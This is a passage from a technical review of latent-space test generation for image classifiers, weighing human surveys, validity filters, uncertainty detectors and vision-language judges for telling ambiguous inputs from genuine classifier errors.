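| 1,177 pictures that 73% of people would give the expected label and 27% another | 100% | About 460 |

The true figure is probably between these extremes, because real pictures vary. Counting the valid pictures that received two different labels would narrow the range considerably. Maryam and colleagues could do this with the answers they already have, though some of the disagreements would come from careless clicks.

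The other 642 reported failures add uncertainty because the results table combines pictures that both raters rejected with pictures that only one rejected. We can't tell how many were plainly not digits or objects. A rater torn between a 4 and a 9 might also choose "Not a handwritten digit", which would put an ambiguous picture in this group. If Maryam and colleagues had instead required raters to name the same class, all pictures with two different labels would be among the 642. Up to about 1,284 of the 1,819 reported failures, or 71%, could then be evenly split, and the lower limit would still be zero.

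### Why Mimicry's averages don't settle it

Weißl and colleagues had about 20 people judge each picture, enough to tell clear pictures from ambiguous ones. In the averages they published for MNIST, 46% of answers were the seed's digit and 42% were the target. Those averages could come from ten pictures that each divided people, or from two groups of clear pictures, one seen as the seed's digit and the other as the target.

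Results for each picture would clearly show whether the individual pictures are ambiguous. If every picture had a 46% chance of looking like the seed's digit to any one person, the share of people who saw that digit would be between about 24% and 68% for nearly all of the ten pictures. If about half of the pictures were clear examples of the seed's digit and the rest clearly were not, the shares would cluster near 0% and 100%.

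Another possibility is that some participants ticked both digits for the same picture, since they could tick several classes. This would be the most direct evidence of ambiguity a survey can collect. The averages allow anywhere from none to 42% of judgements to include both ticks. Weißl and colleagues add the two averages and call the sum boundary preservation, which is 88% for these digits. The number of judgements with both ticks would have been more informative than this sum, which counts those judgements twice.

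### The answer options

Most surveys gave raters no way to report that they were undecided between classes. Riccio and Tonella's ImageNet survey named only two classes, pizza and the classifier's prediction, and naming the prediction may have suggested an interpretation that raters would not have thought of on their own.

The option "Another real-world object" has a different problem, which is that it covers two outcomes. If the object belongs to one of ImageNet's other 998 classes, the picture is valid and its label has changed. If it belongs to none of them, the picture is outside the task. Maryam and colleagues' survey lists eight predicted classes, which weakens the hint but still leaves 991 classes under this option.

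Wei and colleagues had the opposite problem, because their participants had to choose a digit from 0 to 9 and could not reject a picture. If ten people each guess at a meaningless scribble, their answers will be spread over many digits, and the scribble will look highly ambiguous. An automatic filter removed most scribbles beforehand. Its scores matched people's judgements well but not perfectly, with a rank correlation of 0.80. For about a fifth of the pictures, more than 20% of the answers fell outside the two intended digits. Some of those pictures may have resembled a third digit, and others no digit at all.

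Riccio and Tonella's earlier DeepJanus experiment included a confidence rating, and the survey for HyNeA let people answer "unsure". Neither collected enough labels with enough answer options to measure how often people were undecided between two particular classes.

### Careless raters and missing controls

When a study has only a few answers per picture, careless answers look like ambiguity. The surveys by Riccio and Tonella and by Maryam and colleagues each used a single check, which can miss a lot of carelessness. A participant who pays attention to half of the digits and clicks at random on the rest would pass a single check 55% of the time, but would get at least eight of ten checks right only 10% of the time.

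The share of careless participants can vary widely between studies. Wei and colleagues gave everyone ten easy MNIST digits and required at least 70% correct, and 154 of 400 people failed. Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) required 75% on similar checks in a much larger survey of photographs, reported in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, and removed only 14 of 2,571 people. The recruiting websites, instructions and pictures all differed, so we can't tell which group is more like the raters in the test-generation studies.

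Raters may also have trouble with the original pictures, but DLFuzz's 50% label preservation on house numbers in Riccio and Tonella's study doesn't mean that half of the seeds were unreadable. If two raters each independently had a 71% chance of recognising a 5 in any of these pictures, both would recognise it about 50% of the time. By the same calculation, SINVAD's 9% corresponds to each rater having about a 30% chance of seeing a 5. The gap between the two tools is about 41 percentage points for both pairs of raters and individuals.

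Some seeds may be mislabelled in the dataset. This is probably rare, because the tools start from pictures that the classifier labels the same way the dataset does, so a mislabelled seed is used only if the classifier gives it the same wrong label.

Ratings of the unmodified seeds would show how many were hard to read or mislabelled, but neither Riccio and Tonella nor Maryam and colleagues report any. Song and colleagues had panels label real MNIST digits, and Kang and colleagues asked people how much their real seeds resembled two classes. Those results are useful for handwriting but provide little evidence about house numbers or photographs, where raters may struggle more with unaltered pictures.

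### How often people disagree about ordinary photographs

Peterson and colleagues collected enough labels to measure disagreement directly. Their dataset, CIFAR-10H, contains 511,400 human labels for the 10,000 test pictures in CIFAR-10, about 51 per picture. Each participant practised, then labelled 200 pictures, 20 from each class, with no time limit. The order of the ten labels varied between participants, so a habit of clicking in one corner would not favour any class.

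If people are evenly split, the estimated share for one class has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points with 51 labels, and about 40 points with Wei and colleagues' six labels per picture. Peterson and colleagues' controls also kept random errors low, which helps in measuring ambiguity. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021), which introduced another set of human labels for CIFAR pictures, argues that these controls make CIFAR-10H unsuitable for studying ordinary labelling noise.

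Most of the CIFAR-10 pictures were fairly clear. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) used a score based on CIFAR-10H that rises as people's answers depart from the official label. More than 80% of the pictures scored below 0.1. The pictures that classifiers got wrong tended to score higher, and the average score of these errors was higher for more accurate classifiers. We expect the same pattern in latent-space search, but these were ordinary, unaltered test pictures.

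CIFAR-10 pictures are only 32 pixels wide, and Peterson and colleagues chose them partly because low resolution makes people disagree more. People can disagree about larger photographs too. Wei and colleagues repeated their experiment with generated photographs from nine broad ImageNet groups and found it easier to divide people over these than over digits. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs for Uncovering Human Perceptual Variability* (2025), a follow-up on faces, also links networks' decision boundaries to disagreement about which emotion a face expresses.

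### What experts found when they checked ImageNet errors

In *When does dough become a bagel?*, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) reviewed all 676 apparent mistakes that a very accurate ImageNet classifier made on a set of real photographs. Experts had already approved several labels for a photograph where appropriate. Vasudevan and colleagues avoided crowdworkers because non-experts find it hard to judge many of the remaining mistakes.

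Five reviewers voted independently on the 221 predictions that no earlier panel had assessed. They then discussed every picture that had split the vote and took a majority vote. After that, they reviewed all the remaining mistakes in detail.

| Result of the review | Pictures | Share of the 676 |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction correct or unclear, or official label wrong or problematic | 298 | 44% |
| Minor mistake | About 224 | 33% |
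| Major mistake, obvious to someone who knows the classes | About 154 | 23% |

The ambiguous share could be higher or lower than 44%. The 44% includes pictures that are not ambiguous, such as a photograph of a desk with a monitor on it, which clearly shows both objects and so has two correct labels. It also includes pictures whose official label was wrong. But some of the minor mistakes were so subtle that, according to Vasudevan and colleagues, even trained experts might argue about them.

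The review also shows that disagreement can come from a lack of knowledge. The classifier had labelled a yellow car with no obvious taxi markings as a taxi. The reviewers identified the city from a bridge in the background and found pictures of that city's taxis with the same model and style of number plate, which showed that the classifier was right. A survey of 50 people might have classed this picture as ambiguous, but it wasn't ambiguous by Weiss and colleagues' definition, because it contained enough information for an expert to decide.

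A collection of failures can have a much higher share of bad labels than the dataset it draws on, even when no search was used to find them. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) examines ImageNet-Hard, a benchmark of difficult pictures, about half of which come from ImageNet. The audit matched 5,646 of the ImageNet pictures to their originals. Raters in an earlier relabelling project had accepted none of the proposed classes for 39% of the matched pictures, compared with 6% of ImageNet's validation set as a whole.

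Suppose 6% of pictures have no acceptable label and a classifier's answer counts as wrong on all of them. If it also gets 10% of the other pictures wrong, 39% of its apparent failures will be pictures with no acceptable label. A latent-space search selects for disagreement much more strongly, because it creates new pictures until the prediction and the expected label differ.

*Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026), a project to relabel ImageNet's validation set, found that the set's original label errors carry over into test sets derived from it. Testers who take seeds from these sets inherit some of the errors. The project also lists weaknesses in its own labels. Its annotators were not experts on fine-grained classes, and seeing model predictions may have influenced them. Anyone surveying reported failures has to avoid the same problems.

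### A survey that would measure the ambiguous share

A useful survey could start with 300 reported failures, drawn at random from all those one tool found on one dataset. It should also include the 300 pictures from which those searches began. For a VAE, the starting pictures would be the decoded seeds, ideally along with the original test pictures. For a conditional GAN or a diffusion model, they would be the pictures generated before the search. Participants should not know which pictures the search altered, and no participant should see both versions of the same picture.

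Each picture needs about 30 independent labels. Suppose a picture counts as ambiguous if at least 6 of 30 people choose the second most popular class. A picture for which 5% of people would choose that class would be counted as ambiguous about 0.3% of the time, and one for which 35% would choose it would be missed about 2% of the time. Pictures close to the threshold could still be classified either way, so the researchers should publish the labels for every picture and show how the result changes with a stricter or looser threshold. With 300 reported failures, the estimated share that are ambiguous would have a margin of error of about 6 percentage points.

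Participants should first tick every class the picture could plausibly belong to, then choose the most likely one and rate their confidence. They also need separate options for "none of these" and "I can't tell". The survey should shuffle the classes and never single out the classifier's prediction. Easy pictures placed throughout would help identify participants who stop paying attention. Answers for the unmodified seeds would show how much participants disagree about the pictures before the search changes them.

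The researchers could then sort the reported failures by people's choice of the most likely class:

| Answers | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| At least 80% choose the expected class | Genuine error |
| At least 80% choose the classifier's prediction | Label changed, classifier right |
| At least 80% choose the same third class | Label changed, classifier still wrong |
| At least 80% choose "none of these" | Invalid |
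| At least 20% choose each of two classes | Ambiguous |
| Any other pattern | Unresolved |

Showing some pictures twice to the same person would help explain the disagreement. People who change their answers are probably unsure, while those who repeat them may have different but stable habits, such as how they write a 1 or a 7. Wei and colleagues found signs of such habits. For 241 of 246 participants, adjusting a network to some of a person's answers made it better at predicting that person's other answers. A survey should therefore recruit people with varied backgrounds, or at least people similar to those whose handwriting the classifier will read.

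For photographs, a panel of experts should then examine the pictures that divided the participants, as Vasudevan and colleagues' reviewers did. Discussion can reveal decisive evidence, but it also hides the original disagreement, so the experts should vote separately first. Only pictures that the panel leaves undecided are good candidates for true ambiguity.

None of this would be especially expensive. Collecting 30 labels for each of 600 pictures would require 18,000 answers, about 4% of the number in CIFAR-10H. At 200 pictures per person, 90 people could provide them, about a quarter of the number Maryam and colleagues recruited. Peterson and colleagues' participants took 15 minutes on average to label 200 pictures. Even if the extra questions doubled that time, paying everyone $15 an hour would cost less than $700, not counting the recruiting website's fees or the experts' time.

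## Can software tell an ambiguous input from a genuine failure?

Nobody has yet shown that software can reliably separate ambiguous failures from genuine ones. Several research groups have tried to check pictures automatically because a tester can collect 30 human labels for each of 300 reported failures, but a search can report many thousands. The older filters reject pictures that are unlike the training data, but ambiguous digits usually resemble that data. Scores that measure a classifier's uncertainty rise for ambiguous digits, but a latent-space search raises them for nearly every picture it returns. Vision-language models, which answer written questions about images, can often detect that a picture's label has changed, but researchers have hardly tested them on pictures that people label differently.

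### Filters for unfamiliar pictures

*Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models* introduced distribution-aware input validation (DAIV), a filter that uses a VAE trained on the same pictures as the classifier under test. The VAE encodes and rebuilds each new picture, and it rebuilds familiar kinds of pictures well and unfamiliar kinds badly. DAIV scores the fidelity of the rebuilt picture and rejects the input if the score is below a threshold. To set the threshold, the tester needs a second dataset that clearly doesn't belong to the task, such as pictures of clothing for a digit classifier. DAIV tries many thresholds and keeps the one that best separates the two datasets.

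SelfOracle, which comes from research on self-driving cars, doesn't need a second dataset. It measures how badly the VAE rebuilds each training picture and fits a Gamma distribution, a skewed curve for positive numbers, to these errors. The tester chooses a false-alarm rate, and SelfOracle sets the threshold so that only that share of the distribution lies above it. Riccio and Tonella chose 0.01%, so SelfOracle should wrongly reject about one ordinary picture in 10,000.

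They ran both filters on the pictures that their human raters had judged. On average across the two filters and three datasets, the filters agreed with the raters about validity 78% of the time. A rule that accepted every picture would have averaged 88%, because the raters judged most of the pictures valid.

| Pictures | DAIV accepts | SelfOracle accepts | Raters judge valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, SINVAD | 97% | 100% | 100% |
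| MNIST, DLFuzz | 37% | 85% | 100% |
| SVHN, SINVAD | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| SVHN, DeepJanus | 0% | 1% | 61% |
| ImageNet, SINVAD | 100% | 100% | 60% |

Many of the wrongly rejected pictures were readable to people but looked unlike the training data. DLFuzz adds noise to the black background of an MNIST digit, and DeepJanus draws house numbers in plain black and white. On ImageNet, both filters accepted all 80 pictures, including the ones in which people recognised nothing. Riccio and Tonella explain that a VAE trained on such varied photographs learns so many small visual features that it can rebuild almost any image.

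SINVAD and Feature Perturbations, the two tools that use generative models, produced 26 pictures across the three datasets that the raters judged invalid. Both filters accepted all 26, perhaps partly because the pictures came from a decoder trained on similar ones, so a VAE could easily rebuild them.

Neither filter checks the label. If a search turns a 5 into a clean 6, the result resembles thousands of 6s in the training data. The VAE rebuilds it well, the filter accepts it, and the study still reports a failure because the expected label is 5. That is how all of SINVAD's house numbers could pass both filters even though only 9% of the valid ones kept their label. A digit halfway between a 5 and a 6 will probably pass too, because it consists of ordinary strokes on an ordinary background.

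### Filters trained on people's verdicts

Maryam and colleagues' DeepNaqqal learns from human ratings which pictures to reject. The researchers started with Riccio and Tonella's pictures and collected more ratings, bringing the number of ImageNet pictures to 480. They took a network already trained on photographs, replaced its last part with one that returns "valid" or "invalid", and trained only the new part on 70% of the pictures. On the rest, DeepNaqqal agreed with the raters 98% of the time for MNIST, 86% for SVHN and 96% for ImageNet, compared with 83%, 76% and 94% for SelfOracle.

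DeepNaqqal's advantage nearly disappears on house numbers generated by latent-space search. When the researchers trained and tested it on SINVAD's house numbers alone, it agreed with the raters 91.9% of the time. DAIV, SelfOracle and a third older filter all scored 91.3%, the same as a rule that accepts everything would score if 21 of 23 test pictures were valid. DeepNaqqal had a larger lead on SINVAD's ImageNet pictures, where it scored 86% and DAIV scored 78%.

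*Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems* (2025) also trains a filter on human verdicts, using several measures of how much an altered image differs from its original. To save labeling effort, it uses active learning, in which the program chooses which images people label next. This raised average accuracy by a further 7.5%.

Both filters sort pictures only into valid and invalid, so even a perfect one would accept a clean 6 made from a 5. DeepNaqqal's training and test data leave out every picture on which the two raters disagreed about validity, so we don't know how it would classify such pictures, which probably include some of the ambiguous ones.

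### Making pictures with two labels

To test whether a program can detect ambiguity, researchers need pictures known to be ambiguous, and ordinary datasets contain few. Weiss and colleagues built a tool called AmbiGuess to make them. It produced the ambiguous digits mentioned earlier, using autoencoders trained on two classes at a time.

Each of these autoencoders compresses a picture into two numbers, the coordinates of a point. A discriminator compares the encoded pictures with points drawn at random from two separate round clusters, one for each class. Training pushes the encoder to place pictures where the discriminator can't tell them from the random points. In one of the paper's examples, the first class is centred on (−3, 0) and the second on (3, 0), both with a standard deviation of 1. Few training pictures then land near (0, 0), and a picture decoded from that gap should combine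 features of both classes.

AmbiGuess divides the area between the clusters into a grid and estimates a label at the centre of each cell. It drops the cells where one class clearly dominates. It then draws random points from the remaining cells, more often from those where a small move changes the picture most, which makes the results more varied.

The discriminator also supplies the labels. It takes a point z and a class c and returns a score D(z, c), which Weiss and colleagues treat as an estimate of how likely that point is under the class's cluster. They then scale the two scores so that they add up to 1:

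P(c₁ | z) = D(z, c₁) / (D(z, c₁) + D(z, c₂))

For the test set, they kept only pictures whose two class probabilities differed by at most 0.25, so the least even split is 62.5% to 37.5%. They trained 20 autoencoders for each pair of classes and released 20,000 training pictures and 10,000 test pictures for each of MNIST and FashionMNIST.

These probabilities depend on where the point lies between the clusters. They would match the share of people who give each label only if people's labels changed at the same rate across the gap. Weiss and colleagues discarded any autoencoder whose discriminator classified fewer than 90% of ordinary digits correctly. This is a sensible check on the clear digits at either end, but not on the labels in the middle.

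The researchers then tested the AmbiGuess pictures on four types of classifier. Top-1 accuracy, the usual measure, is the share of pictures for which the labelled class gets the highest score. Top-2 accuracy also counts pictures for which the labelled class gets the second-highest score. Top-pair accuracy is stricter than top-2 because it requires the two highest scores to belong to the two classes the picture was meant to combine.

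| Training data | Top-1 | Top-2 | Top-pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST and ambiguous digits | 0.53 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| MNIST only | 0.42 | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| FashionMNIST and ambiguous clothing | 0.51 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| FashionMNIST only | 0.32 | 0.49 | 0.14 |

We would expect a top-1 accuracy near one half and a top-2 accuracy near 1 if each picture had two almost equally likely labels. The result after mixed training shows that a network can identify which two classes went into a picture, but not that people see both. Weiss and colleagues describe a picture that most people would call a 0, with a barely visible slanted line inside it. The line led the discriminator to give the digit 1 a high probability as well. A classifier trained on similar pictures could learn that a faint line means "0 or 1" and score well on all three measures.

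Weiss and colleagues looked through 300 random pictures from each test set and considered only a few of the digits clearly unambiguous or invalid. The clothing pictures looked less natural, because hardly any item could pass for either a shoe or a bag, and many pictures were an overlay of the two. The researchers didn't survey other people, and they list a large human experiment as future work.

### What people made of a similar dataset

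Mukhoti and colleagues made the Ambiguous-MNIST dataset by blending the latent vectors of two digits in a VAE, decoding the result, and drawing a label at random according to the scores of an existing MNIST classifier. In *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026) later recruited 480 people to label part of this dataset and some ordinary MNIST digits. About six people saw each picture, and they answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" separately for each of the ten digits, so one person could say yes to both 4 and 9.

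| | Ordinary MNIST digits | Ambiguous-MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| People's answers differed | 40% | 81% |
| People's most common label differed from the original label | About 3% | About 33% |

Most of the generated digits therefore caused some disagreement. But a single different answer counts as disagreement on this measure, and the figure for ordinary digits shows how easily that happens. For a third of the generated digits, the label people chose most often was not the one in the dataset. This is partly a result of drawing labels at random, since even perfect scores would often produce the less popular label when people are almost evenly split on a picture.

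The survey also shows that a network can learn machine-made labels that people don't share. When Pavlovic and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on the dataset's own labels, it matched those labels for 88% of the test pictures on which people's answers differed. The same network trained on people's answers matched the dataset's labels for at most 59% of these pictures. For the same reason, AmbiGuess's high top-pair accuracy after mixed training can't replace a human survey.

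Weiss and colleagues found that 37% of the pictures in Ambiguous-MNIST have a label with only one class. They designed every picture in their own AmbiGuess test set to have two, but those labels may be better or worse than Ambiguous-MNIST's.

### Sixteen detectors

Weiss and colleagues used their pictures to compare 16 detectors, programs that score each input by how likely it is to cause trouble. They measured each detector by its AUC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen problem picture higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and random scores give 0.5.

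This table shows results for five of the detectors on MNIST. Corrupted pictures are digits with added effects that leave the label clear, and adversarial pictures contain changes designed to fool the network. The last column uses pictures of clothing.

| Detector | Ambiguous | Adversarial | Corrupted | Clothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Entropy of 20 networks | 0.97 | Not tested | 0.83 | 0.84 |
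| Autoencoder | 0.62 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| MDSA | 0.31 | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| LSA | 0.17 | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.77 |

Softmax entropy measures how evenly a classifier spreads its scores. The autoencoder uses reconstruction error, as SelfOracle does. MDSA and LSA compare the classifier's internal activations for a picture with its activations for training pictures of the predicted class. MDSA measures how far the picture's activations are from the training activations, allowing for how much the training activations normally vary, and LSA estimates how rare the picture's activations are.

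The ranking reverses between the first column and the others. Entropy is best at finding ambiguous digits but among the weakest at finding clothing, while the autoencoder and MDSA are nearly perfect at finding clothing but poor at finding ambiguous digits. Weiss and colleagues explain that the classifiers' training data contained many similar ambiguous digits, so methods that look for unusual pictures miss them.

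An AUC well below 0.5 means the ambiguous digits usually looked more typical than real ones. The generator may have contributed to this if its digits vary less than real handwriting. Whatever the cause, making a filter like MDSA stricter would remove odd but clear handwriting before it removed ambiguous digits, so a tester looking for genuine errors would lose some of the most interesting pictures.

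The autoencoder also failed when the researchers gave digits to a clothing classifier, with an AUC of 0.49. An autoencoder that has learned to rebuild complicated pictures can also rebuild simple ones. This agrees with Riccio and Tonella's explanation of why DAIV and SelfOracle accepted everything on ImageNet.

### Why entropy does less well on search results

The AUC of 0.97 comes from classifiers trained on both MNIST and 20,000 ambiguous digits from the same tool. A classifier under test normally hasn't had this extra training, and Weiss and colleagues don't report the detectors' results without it. Entropy would probably still be somewhat useful, since after ordinary training it averaged 0.73 on the ambiguous digits and 0.10 on ordinary ones. But top-pair accuracy was low after that training, so the classifier was often uncertain between the wrong digits.

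The comparison was also between ambiguous digits and the ordinary test set, nearly all of which a good classifier labels correctly and with high confidence. A tester with a list of reported failures has the harder task of separating ambiguous digits from clear digits that the classifier gets wrong, and none of the 16 AUCs measures performance on that task.

Latent-space search makes the task harder still. Entropy is calculated as

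H = −Σ pᵢ · log pᵢ

The entropy of a classifier's scores is about 0.15 for a clear 5 with scores of 0.97, 0.02 and 0.01. Suppose one search thickens the strokes of the 5 until the classifier labels it a 6, though people still see a 5. A second search closes the lower curve until people can't tell whether it is a 5 or a 6. Both searches stop as soon as the 6 gets the higher score, perhaps at 0.48 for the 5, 0.51 for the 6 and 0.01 for another digit. The entropy is then about 0.74 for both images, although the first is a genuine error and the second is ambiguous.

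The problem is greatest for Mimicry, because Weißl and colleagues designed it to find inputs with equal class scores. As the search gets better at this, the entropies of its results differ less. A search that takes larger steps, or that rewards a confident wrong answer, will produce more varied entropies, but a low entropy could come from either a clean 6 or a 5 that the classifier confidently misreads.

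Weiss and colleagues had a similar concern about Ambiguous-MNIST. Its makers selected images partly by a classifier's uncertainty, which could unfairly help or hurt any detector that uses a similar score. Weiss and colleagues therefore kept such scores out of AmbiGuess. A tester who filters search results by the score that guided the search has the same problem.

### A second opinion from other networks

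A separately trained network avoids part of this problem, because the search adjusted the picture to equalize the scores of the classifier under test, not that network's. If the classifier under test labels a picture a 6 and several other networks label it a 5 with high confidence, a genuine error becomes more likely. If they also label it a 6, the correct label has probably changed. But networks trained on the same data can make the same mistakes, and we still need to check whether the pictures that networks label differently are the ones that people label differently.

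*Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (2026) compared eight networks with the human labels in CIFAR-10H and in FER+, a dataset of facial expressions. For each picture, it checked whether the networks all gave the same label and whether the people did. On CIFAR-10H, the networks and the people were either both unanimous or both divided for only 47% of the pictures. On 5,044 of the 10,000 pictures, the networks were unanimous but the people were divided.

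Those numbers exaggerate the mismatch, because one different answer among about 51 counts as human disagreement. If each person clicks on the wrong class 1% of the time, about 40% of perfectly clear pictures will have at least one wrong answer. The facial expressions provide stronger evidence of a mismatch. Networks and people each disagreed among themselves on 1,376 of these pictures. For 497 of them (36%), most of the networks missed people's most common label, so networks and people may be divided about different things even when both are divided on the same picture.

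Wei and colleagues also found that an ordinary network's uncertainty poorly predicted which pictures people would disagree about. A panel of ordinary networks can therefore help a tester decide which failures to examine first, but agreement among the networks is weak evidence that people would agree.

### Asking a vision-language model whether a picture is valid

A vision-language model is trained on a far wider range of pictures than an MNIST classifier, and a tester can ask it directly what a picture shows. In the DeepNaqqal study, Maryam and colleagues asked GPT-4o, GPT-5.1 and the open model LLaVA to judge each picture against a written definition of validity. They left examples out of the prompt because the models tended to repeat the examples' labels regardless of what the new picture showed.

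GPT-5.1 did best of the three, agreeing with the raters 78% of the time on MNIST, 75% on SVHN and 92% on ImageNet. These scores were slightly below SelfOracle's on every dataset and well below DeepNaqqal's on MNIST and SVHN. On SINVAD's house numbers, GPT-5.1 scored 84% and GPT-4o 69%. Only about 9% of those pictures were invalid, so accepting all of them would have scored 91%, and most of GPT-4o's mistakes must have been rejections of house numbers that people could read. On SINVAD's ImageNet pictures, GPT-5.1 scored 68% and GPT-4o 49%.

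The models may have rejected some pictures for looking artificial, even though an unrealistic picture can be valid. *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images* (2026) reports that a Gemini model asked to judge realism accepted 99% of real photographs but only 44% of those with synthetic effects. Agreement among the study's models was moderate, with kappas from 0.37 to 0.69. The study had no human raters, so we can't tell how many of the rejected images people would also have rejected.

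Newer models may judge validity better, but the label would still be unchecked, because the question was whether the picture showed a digit, not which one.

### Asking whether the label has changed

*VLTest* (Duan, Lin and Yang, 2026) asks a vision-language model a more useful question. It tests other vision-language models rather than ordinary classifiers, on tasks such as deciding whether a caption matches a photograph. It still alters the photographs in the latent space of a model, one that represents each image as a grid of entries from a fixed codebook, and it adapts SINVAD to the same model for comparison.

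The study's judge, Llama-4-Maverick, first receives the original input with its correct answer and then the altered input. It classifies the correct answer as unchanged, the correct answer as changed, or the input as invalid, and it can also abstain. It hasn't yet received the tested model's answer, so that answer can't influence its decision. In a separate call, the judge receives the model's answer and evaluates whether that answer is wrong. The study confirms a failure only if the judge finds that the correct answer is unchanged and the model's answer is wrong.

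The judge confirmed between 86% and 92% of the failures caused by a change to the photograph alone, depending on the task and the model under test. Nine graduate students from outside the project then checked samples of the confirmed failures. Two of them labelled each input, also before seeing the model's answer, and a third resolved disagreements.

| Source of the altered photographs | Confirmed failures checked | People agreed |
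|---|---|---|
| Adapted SINVAD | 60 | 53 (88%) |
| VLTest's own generator | 120 | 109 (91%) |

The students also agreed with 85% to 95% of the judge's rejections in each group they checked, though those samples came from tests that changed both the photograph and the text. These results are good, and they are stronger evidence than the validity studies because both the judge and the people considered whether the old answer still applied.

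However, the rates depend on the mix of pictures. For VLTest's generator, the judge confirmed about 89 of every 100 failures from altered photographs. If 91% of the confirmed failures were genuine and people would agree with about 90% of the rejections, then about 82 of the 100 were genuine. The judge would have confirmed nearly all of those 82, but also 8 of the 18 false ones.

In Maryam and colleagues' survey of three generators, human checkers confirmed only 35% of the reported failures. Given 100 such failures, a judge with the same error rates would confirm about 35 genuine ones and 29 false ones, so only just over half of its confirmed failures would be genuine. In practice it might do better, because a 5 that has become a clear 6 should be easier to spot than a small change to a photograph, or it might do worse on pictures that are hard even for people. Until someone tests this, an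 agreement rate of about 90% on one kind of picture is a poor guide to the rate on another.

Duan and colleagues don't report how the judge behaved when two answers were defensible. Their results combine abstentions with invalid inputs, which together made up only 2% of all reported failures. The judge had no option for marking the old answer as possible but no longer certain. The human labels don't record this uncertainty either, because the third student's vote turned most disagreements into a single answer.

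### Models seldom call a tie

Studies of other tasks suggest that vision-language models commit to one answer more readily than people do. In *Whose Values Are Generated?* (2026), people and three models compared 60 pairs of generated images to decide which image in each pair gave stronger evidence of a particular value. Most people answered "about the same" for 30 of the pairs, while most of the models did so for only 5. When people preferred one image, the models preferred the same one in 22 of 30 cases.

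The three models also agreed with one another more often than the people did (74% of the time compared with 54%), so agreement among three models is not equivalent to agreement among three independent people. *VISOR* (2026), which used vision-language models to judge whether robots had completed their tasks, found another kind of error in borderline cases. The models often counted a task as successful when an arm had almost put an object in the right place.

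Comparing values or judging a robot is very different from naming a digit, so these results only suggest what might happen with digits. If the same tendency applies, a model asked to name a digit that could be a 4 or a 9 will pick one without mentioning the other. Testers would then count the ambiguous picture as either a genuine error or a changed label. Showing VLTest's judge the original input may also favour the old label, since someone who has just seen a clear 9 may find it easier to see a 9 in the altered picture. In one of the mistakes the students found, the judge had missed a change in the correct answer.

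### Training a filter on disagreement

A network can learn to predict disagreement between people if its training data include that disagreement. Wei and colleagues' network did so after further training on people's answers. Pavlovic and colleagues found that networks trained on the full range of people's answers matched human uncertainty more closely than networks trained on a single label per picture. About six answers per picture were enough to see the benefit.

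A tester could do the same with reported failures. Some answers from the survey proposed earlier could be used to train a network or to choose the wording of a question for a vision-language model, with the rest kept for testing. Either model should estimate what share of people would choose each class instead of giving one label. It should not receive the classifier's prediction, and the tester should try it with and without the seed to find out whether the seed affects the answer.

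The test should then report two rates: how often the program flags a picture that divided people, and how often it flags any other reported failure. With these rates, even an imperfect program can help to estimate how many failures are ambiguous. If it flags a share f of all failures, a share a of the ambiguous ones and a share b of the others, the ambiguous share is

(f − b) / (a − b)

Suppose the program flags 80% of the ambiguous failures and 10% of the others. If it flags 4,000 of 10,000 new failures, then f is 0.4 and the formula gives 0.3 / 0.7, or about 43%. About 4,300 of the failures would be ambiguous, including about 860 that the program missed, and about 570 of the flagged failures would not be ambiguous. The estimate is reliable only if the two rates still apply to the new pictures. They may not after someone retrains the classifier or changes the generator, because the search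 will then end in different places. The tester would then need people to label a new sample.

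## Can the search be kept inside one class?

None of the constraints researchers have tried can guarantee that an image keeps its class. Most keep latent vectors in the region where the generative model produces good images, but that region contains all the classes and the borders between them. Others limit the distance from the seed, which is closer to what a tester needs, but a short move can turn a 4 into a 9. A constraint can still raise the share of reported failures that people confirm. The clearest evidence is a small study of truncation, which moves latent vectors towards their average.

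### Clamping values to the training range

Clamping rules out the most extreme vectors by moving any value outside the range seen in training to the nearest edge of that range. Maryam and colleagues clamp the latent vector, while Feature Perturbations clamps the generator's internal values.

The limits apply to each number separately, so together they form a box, and when a box has many dimensions, much of its volume is near the corners. Take a GAN with 100 latent numbers drawn from a standard normal distribution. A typical vector has a length of about √100 = 10. If the training values ran from −4 to 4, the clamp would still allow a vector with every number at its limit, which has a length of 40. The box also contains the vectors of all the training pictures, whatever their class, so a search in a VAE's latent space can move from a clear 5 to a clear 6 without reaching any of the limits.

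Riccio and Tonella think the lack of such a limit is probably why SINVAD preserved labels less often than Feature Perturbations on house numbers (9% compared with 46%) and produced fewer valid pictures on ImageNet. This is a conjecture, because the study compared two complete tools and did not run either one both with and without the limit.

Some of the study's other results don't fit the conjecture. On MNIST, SINVAD kept slightly more labels (58% compared with 54%). On house numbers, more of its pictures were valid (90% compared with 81%), although clamping should protect validity first. SINVAD's VAE lacks a class input, which could explain the gap in labels on house numbers, but then we would expect a similar gap on MNIST. The ImageNet result is better evidence, because both tools used BigGAN there, though they altered different parts of it.

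Maryam and colleagues clamped every run. They write that preliminary experiments showed that clamping was essential for validity, but they give no figures. People confirmed only 35% of the failures their search reported with the clamp, so clamping is not enough to ensure validity. Still, a tester has little reason to leave it out, because it takes little compute and excludes none of the training vectors.

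### Taking smaller steps

A shorter step seems an obvious way to stay near the seed. Maryam and colleagues ran each search with two starting steps, one ten times the other, and found no clear evidence that the larger one harmed validity or labels. Their results table mostly supports this. It lists how many of the valid pictures kept the expected label:

| Task | Smaller step | Larger step |
|---|---|---|
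| MNIST | 13 of 28 (46%) | 90 of 175 (51%) |
| SVHN | 27 of 54 (50%) | 27 of 78 (35%) |
| CIFAR-10 | 38 of 85 (45%) | 46 of 88 (52%) |
| ImageNet, teddy bear | 71 of 153 (46%) | 78 of 167 (47%) |
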